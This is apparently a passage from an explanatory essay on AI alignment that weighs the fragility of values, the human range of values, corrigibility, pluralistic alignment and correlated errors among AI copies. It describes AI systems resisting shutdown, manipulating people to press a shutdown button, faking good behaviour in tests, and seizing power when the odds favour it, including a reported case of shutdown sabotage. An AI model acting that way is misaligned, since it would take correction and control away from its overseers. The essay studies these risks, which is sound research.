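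Mistakes also matter less when a system generates faces. Grace once saw a generated face that was bright green goo, and the only harm was an odd picture that developers could learn from. If a system that controlled a power grid made a comparable mistake, developers might not get the chance to learn from it.

How much of this applies to real AI systems depends on how hard they search. Grace doubts that developers will want systems that pursue a goal by every possible means, partly because such systems would cause expensive surprises long before they could cause a catastrophe. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who try to help the company in unforeseen ways. Jenner and Treutlein reply that people will want AI to achieve things humanity has so far failed to achieve. Any system that can do this reliably must find methods nobody has thought of, and many of these will involve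 gaining resources or manipulating people.

Whether differences within the human range are acceptable seems to depend on the kind of work a system does. A system that tidies houses can stay close to what people do, so an error within the human range would probably have modest effects. If a system designs new technology, its behaviour in familiar cases is a much weaker guide to what it will do in unfamiliar ones.

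### Would other people pass the test?

Carlsmith's main question is whether the argument for fragility, if it works at all, also applies to other people. The argument concerns any two slightly different standards under strong optimisation, including those held by humans. Nobody has shown that people's shared bodies, genes and ways of thinking are enough to keep their values from diverging in extreme cases.

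Some of Yudkowsky's examples of worthless futures appeal to some people. Carlsmith has friends who see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with living in a perfect illusion. If they would still think so after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard they would waste the universe almost as thoroughly as an AI that turned it into paperclips, the usual example of a pointless goal. People with nearly identical outlooks may also want very different futures. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They often agree about present-day problems, but with unlimited power classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might leave it empty.

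The usual explanation of how an AI's values could go wrong seems to fit people too. Soares expects the first advanced AIs to have many conflicting motives, and their final goals to depend on how they happen to resolve the conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its goals, so many different sets of goals could survive reflection. People also have conflicting motives, and if there are no moral facts for them to discover, nothing outside them corrects their goals either. Many people also care most about themselves and their families. Two completely selfish people with the same tastes would still want different futures, because each would want to be the one whose tastes are satisfied.

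If you followed this reasoning to its end, you could trust nobody but yourself, and not even yourself next year, since a book or a love affair might change your values slightly. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and thinks that a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. Anyone who agrees has to give up or qualify some part of the argument for fragility. If modest differences between people would not ruin the future, some modest differences between people and AI systems might not ruin it either. But this inference applies only to AI errors that resemble human differences, and the error in the example of the building with false camera pictures does not resemble them.

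Carlsmith also suggests that people with different values live together safely because no one person controls everything. Laws, rivals and incentives limit each person's power, so nobody has to find out what the others would do with unlimited power. People accept one another's differences under these limits, and an AI system that escaped them would not be in the same situation. Carlsmith has since argued for giving AI systems limited roles.

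Dividing power among many AI systems would not be enough to protect people. If all the systems were indifferent to people and much stronger, people would have nothing to offer them and no way to defend themselves. One reader of the essay thought this worry went too far if it meant that every newcomer with different values makes us worse off. Population growth also reduces each person's share of power, but few would prefer to live on an Earth with a tenth as many people. The reader agreed that it would be different if AI systems were warlike or allied against humans.

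### Agreement after reflection

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, a 2024 article written mainly by Grace, describes differences in human values as a danger in themselves. A utilitarian and a Christian may work together against poverty. With much more power, the utilitarian might replace people with systems that produce pleasure efficiently, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would regard the other's future as a terrible loss, and AI could give either of them the power to bring about their own.

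The article mentions the counterargument that people might largely agree after extensive reflection. This is more plausible if there are moral facts that careful thinkers would tend to discover. Carlsmith says that convergence among most people is a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. People would also have to reflect in the right way, and many may not want to.

If reflection led everyone to nearly the same values, other people's values would no longer be dangerous, which would solve one problem for Grace's argument. It would also create another, because the range of human values after reflection would be very narrow and an AI system would have to end up within it. The system might do so if it started anywhere in the current human range and reflected as people do, and its early errors would then hardly matter. But if people converge because they share inherited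 feelings that the AI lacks, it could start with values similar to theirs and end up with very different ones.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 Forethought essay, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask how easily society could reach a future that is nearly as good as possible. They examine moral views on which value can grow without limit and views on which it cannot, and conclude that most plausible views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. They see little reason to expect people's views to become less fussy after reflection.

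In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) also discusses the possibility that value is a product of many factors. For example, the value of a future might be the product of ten scores between 0 and 1, for such things as freedom, the treatment of animals and the absence of war. A future that scores 0.9 on all ten would then have only 35% of the possible value (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and one that scores 0.8 on all ten would have 11%. Shortfalls reduce value much more here than in the earlier product of x and y, whose exponents added up to 1, so that losing a tenth of both goods reduced the value by only a tenth.

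A narrow target is not necessarily hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce something that can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a shorter introduction to the series, describes two ways in which society might hit a narrow target. Most people might come to hold the right moral view and want to act on it, or a minority might hold it and get most of what matters by compromising with everyone else.

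If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, an AI system inside the human range that shaped the future alone would probably miss most of the possible value, as would most people. Grace's comparison would still hold but would be less reassuring, because the system could do no worse than other people and still fall far short of what was possible. An AI system that took control might also end the arguments and bargaining through which people could have found something better. In that case, its takeover would be worse than ordinary human disagreement, even if its values were ordinary.

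### The worst of the human range

The human range includes Stalin's values, so an AI system with those values would pass any test that checked only whether its values were human.

Grace's claim about expectations therefore needs a stronger condition. AI systems' values must fall within the region and be no more likely than people's values to fall near its cruel edge. If training tended to produce systems with little sympathy, the expected result would be much worse than if a person were picked at random, even if every system resembled some actual person. Measuring distance from the average would not detect this tendency, since a saint and a tyrant may be equally far from the average in different directions.

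However, people who fight their way to absolute power are probably more ruthless than a randomly chosen person, so an AI system with ordinary values could be better than whoever would otherwise win. This would count in favour of the AI only if someone was going to end up with that much power anyway.

When power is divided, differences between people offer some protection against catastrophic decisions if the people act independently. Suppose that one person in 20 would do something catastrophic with absolute power, and that a decision requires five people chosen at random to agree. If each acts independently, the chance that all five are dangerous is one in 3.2 million (20⁵). Five copies of one AI system, with values drawn from the same range, would all be dangerous or all be safe, so the chance would still be one in 20. Different AI models would fall somewhere between these cases. Studies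 so far have found similarities in their errors and choices, which suggests that they would offer less protection than the same number of people.

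## Standards other than the human range

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) proposes judging AI systems by what their role requires. People similarly give a cleaner the keys to their house if they know the cleaner will do the work and won't steal, without asking what the cleaner would do with unlimited power.

### Following instructions or shaping the future

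Carlsmith is answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares that Hanson also disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave AI systems with strange drives, and they think a superintelligent system would take over the world to satisfy them. Carlsmith thinks AI motives may well be strange, but denies that this alone makes disaster likely.

Yudkowsky uses "sovereign" for an AI with values so good that people could safely let it shape the whole future, even if they had no way to stop it. Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that small flaws in a sovereign's values would ruin that future, and that current training is too imprecise to build a safe one. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of such a flaw in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement. An AI that wanted to preserve people might first alter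 them to suit its other preferences, much as people who want to preserve nature might remove the parasites that cause agony.

But even a sovereign with perfect values would take control away from people. Carlsmith thinks developers should instead build AI systems that follow instructions and reject any chance to resist shutdown, seize power, or otherwise go rogue. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off.

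Corrigibility may leave more room for error because it concerns actions more than outcomes. An honest person who sees that a statement would be a lie doesn't make it, even if telling the truth now will lead them to tell five lies later. Someone trying to minimise the number of lies would lie now to prevent the other five. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Two honest people may also disagree about unusual cases, and we can often trust both. Similarly, an image classifier can recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs even though it can misclassify altered pictures that would not fool a person. As with generated faces, a slightly wrong concept matters much more in a search for the most cat-like image possible. Carlsmith thinks rejecting rogue actions is more like recognising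 cats than like searching for that image.

An AI might also want power to some extent and still not try to seize it. Carlsmith's account has four parts: how satisfied the AI is with its best safe option (S), how much it wants the power (A), how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt (F), and how averse it is to the means (I). If an attempt would succeed with probability p, one simple way to combine them is that the AI tries only if

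p·A − (1 − p)·F − I > S.

Suppose that A and F are both 100, S is 50 and I is 20. With a 50% chance of success, the left side is −20, which is less than S, so the AI does not try. With a 99% chance, the left side is 78, which is more than S, so the AI tries. Its aversion, I, would have to be at least 48 to prevent this. Developers who limit an AI's opportunities can therefore rely less on its aversion.

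This standard can give a different result from the human range. People resist being killed or having their values changed by force, so an AI with thoroughly human values might resist shutdown. An AI that cared about schmonesty could be safer in its role, even though no human has ever had that value.

### Whether obedience would last

Yudkowsky and Soares also regard corrigibility as a worthwhile aim, but they do not think current methods can achieve it. In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, they argue that training would produce rough substitutes that would look right at first but fail as the AI became more capable. An AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if nobody changes the goal or switches the AI off. Solving hard problems also requires finding ways around obstacles, and a safeguard can be an obstacle to an AI's goal.

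*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle. U₁ scores how well an AI follows its instructions, and U₂ scores how cleanly it shuts down. Developers want the AI to pursue U₁ until someone presses a button, and U₂ after that. An AI that pursued only U₁ would protect itself from the button, so the developers might give it a single score V, equal to U₁ if nobody presses the button and U₂ if somebody does.

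If the AI expects 10 points for continuing to work and 6 for shutting down, it will try to keep people away from the button. The developers could rescale U₂ so that shutting down is also worth 10, but the AI would be indifferent only until its prospects changed. If a setback reduced the value of working to 7, the AI could gain 3 points by frightening someone into pressing the button. Yudkowsky and Soares held workshops with mathematicians on the problem, and nobody found a good solution.

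Carlsmith thinks this research has concentrated too much on agents that maximise one consistent score over time. An AI that only checks whether each action follows its instructions need not work that way. But Carlsmith concedes that people will want some AI systems to pursue long-term goals, such as making money over ten years, which brings back much of the problem. If such a system refuses to lie, it may find a way to gain power without lying. If a rule carries too little weight, the AI will break it when the stakes are high, but a rule with unlimited weight could make the AI focus excessively on the slightest risk of breaking it. Max Harms, whom Robert Wiblin interviewed in 2025, would avoid the conflict by making corrigibility the AI's only goal. Harms acknowledged that there had been essentially no experiments on the idea.

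The two sides also disagree about how far good behaviour has to carry over from training. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations unlike those in its training, because it would have so many new options. Carlsmith replies that developers could increase an AI's abilities while it has no opportunity to take over, test it thoroughly at that level, and only then give it more freedom.

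When Carlsmith presented the argument in a talk in December 2025, an audience member described a case where this might be impossible. A company has just invented a new kind of AI, China has stolen the company's previous system, and the company's managers want a million copies of the new one running the research as soon as possible. Carlsmith agreed that safety methods developed for the old kind of AI might not work on the new one. He also concedes that strange motives make an AI harder to predict, and that an AI faking good behaviour would undermine the tests. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking personally, considers it extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligent systems with strange drives, and hopes less powerful systems will help find an alternative.

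Carlsmith is right that strangeness alone does not imply catastrophe. Nobody has shown that a slightly wrong version of corrigibility would usually lead an AI to seek power. But this does not show that developers can train an adequate version, and the evidence from current models is hard to interpret. For example, Palisade Research reported that an AI had sabotaged a shutdown button, but a commenter on *Why Corrigibility Is Hard and Important* pointed out that the researcher Neel Nanda had investigated and found that the models were confused about what they were supposed to do.

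### Representing disagreement

An AI that follows instructions still has to decide what to say when someone asks whether assisted dying should be legal. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object to training AI systems on average preferences because this treats differences between people as noise. Some of the variation in surveys is noise, as retests show, but much of it is disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues therefore think an AI also has to get the spread of human values right, so a system that matched the average perfectly could still fail.

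*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes three ways of achieving pluralistic alignment and illustrates them with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets. Suppose that 50% of residents want many more, 30% want more with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

- Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers, here all three. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
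- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a viewpoint the user chooses, such as one that puts access for people with limited mobility first.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the population does, here 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

An AI could cover many reasonable views by listing every view it can think of, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring both coverage and validity. Suppose that people hold five reasonable views and an AI presents four, three of which are among the five. Its coverage is 3/5, or 60%, and its validity is 3/4, or 75%. Adding invented views would lower its validity without improving its coverage. A cautious, centrist answer does not ensure good coverage either. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models that covered more views tended to be less politically neutral. *Overton Pluralistic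 Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present several views, whereas an earlier method had to combine the output of several models.

Steerable pluralism requires an AI to represent the viewpoint a user names accurately, not just to change its answers when the user names one. Suppose that two equally large groups support a policy at rates of 80% and 20%, and an AI asked to speak for each group reverses the figures. Its average across the two groups, 50%, is correct, but its figure for each group is wrong by 60 percentage points. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports a related problem with AI systems that make decisions for organisations. In one area, models made similarly accurate decisions but differed greatly in how well they followed the organisation's way of reaching them.

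Sorensen and colleagues tested distributional pluralism by comparing language models' survey answers with people's, before and after the training that turns the models into assistants. Their measure of distance is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution. Training increased the distance between Google's Gemma and Americans from 0.36 to 0.52. For comparison, the distance between Americans and Japanese people was 0.26. Nearly all the other comparisons also showed an increase. These models are old, but newer ones have similar problems. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites a finding by Röttger and colleagues that models from different companies lean the same way on political topics.

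The distance can also be small when an AI omits an answer entirely. If people split 70%, 20% and 10% between three answers and an AI splits 70%, 30% and 0%, only 10 percentage points would have to move for the two splits to match, but the AI never gives the answer that one person in ten would give.

Much of this remains untested. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works published up to October 2026. Only four met their criteria for testing whether an AI covers the range of views in a human population, and none of the four tested this separately for different countries or social groups.

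### Views that an AI should not reproduce

An AI that matched a population perfectly would sometimes behave like its worst members. If 1% of people would accept a bribe, such an AI would accept 10,000 of every million bribes it was offered. Sorensen and colleagues recognise that a common opinion would appear often in the AI's answers even if it was harmful. They suggest limiting the AI to reasonable answers and possibly barring some viewpoints, such as hate speech.

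Someone then has to decide what is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or a significant part of the population agrees with it, and they allow further restrictions for safety. Without such restrictions, a widespread prejudice would qualify, while a small minority's view that later gained wide acceptance might not. An AI might also mislead people by presenting a well-supported view and a poorly supported one as equally credible. Saying how much support each has would help, though Sorensen and colleagues note that language models were bad at this in 2024.

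Representing several views also does not settle what to do when only one action is possible. The city must eventually choose a plan for its streets. Sorensen and colleagues discuss a family of formulas for combining people's ratings u₁ to uₙ into a single score:

W = ((1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

A higher α gives more weight to the people who like a plan least. When α is exactly 1, a different formula applies. Suppose that three residents rate one plan 9, 9 and 1, and another 5, 5 and 5. If α is 0, W is the ordinary average, and the first plan wins 6.3 to 5. If α is 2, the second wins 5 to about 2.5. The city could not determine which α to use just by finding out exactly how many people hold each view.

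### The same error in every copy

A person with a flawed sense of what is reasonable can advise only so many people, but a company can run copies of one AI system in millions of conversations at once. In some situations, the same error rate is therefore more dangerous in an AI system than in a person.

Suppose that 1,001 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each independently gets it wrong 10% of the time. About 100 of them will be wrong on average, but the majority will be wrong only if at least 501 are. For an error rate q below one half and an odd number of voters n, the probability of a wrong majority is less than

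(2√(q(1 − q)))ⁿ,

which is 0.6¹⁰⁰¹, or about 1 in 10²²². Even 11 people would produce a wrong majority only about once in 3,400 votes. The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic argument in 1785. But 1,001 identical copies of an AI that answer in the same way all err together, so their majority is wrong 10% of the time.

The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases. If each person or copy handles a separate, minor matter, the total harm over the years may also be much the same. Copying does more damage when many decisions affect the same person or produce one outcome. If ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants and their errors are independent, all ten will reject only one good applicant in ten billion. If they all use the same system and it judges each applicant the same way for every employer, all ten will reject one in ten. Sorensen and colleagues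 cite earlier research that found greater unfairness when many decision makers relied on the same algorithms.

In practice, copies of an AI model receive different instructions and information, and their answers usually involve some randomness. If an odd detail in one conversation leads a copy astray, other copies may notice the mistake, but they are much less likely to notice one that comes from their shared training. Carlsmith hopes that if some copies go rogue in unusual situations, people can use the rest to deal with them. This is reasonable if the cause is peculiar to a few copies, but not if the same situation would make all of them go rogue. A clear advantage of copying is that developers who discover an error can correct every copy at once, far faster than anyone could retrain a large group of people.

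People's errors are not independent either. People follow the same news, copy one another and share many biases, and whole electorates have thought it right to deny women the vote. Suppose that 5% of questions are misleading, and each person gets 70% of these wrong but only 6.8% of the others. Each person is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong on nearly all the misleading questions, or about 5% of the total, and adding more people will not help. That error rate is far higher than for independent voters but half that of the identical copies. In this example, the errors of any two people correlate at about 0.2. The errors of different AI models on everyday norms correlated at about 0.5, so a group of different models may benefit less from its size than a group of people does.

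### Checks and divided power

Besides majorities, societies rely on appeal courts, auditors, journalists and elections, which can correct a decision or remove the person who made it. Such checks work best when the checker makes different mistakes from the person being checked. If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer catches nine in ten of its errors, errors remain in only 1% of cases. A copy of the AI might catch none of them, and its approval could make people more confident in the mistakes. So a human reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still be useful, as long as the reviewer has time to examine the cases and doesn't simply defer to the AI.

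Requiring several people to agree makes a catastrophic decision less likely, but it also blocks some good ones. Suppose two independent officials must both approve a proposal, and each wrongly approves 10% of bad proposals and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. Only 1% of bad proposals will pass, but 19% of good ones will fail (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). That tradeoff may be good for irreversible decisions, such as giving an AI control of weapons, but bad for routine work.

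Carlsmith notes that many people expect a balance of power to reduce the danger from slightly flawed values, but he has not seen a strong explanation of why it would. The calculations suggest a partial explanation, which is that dividing power helps if those who hold it make different mistakes and can stop one another.
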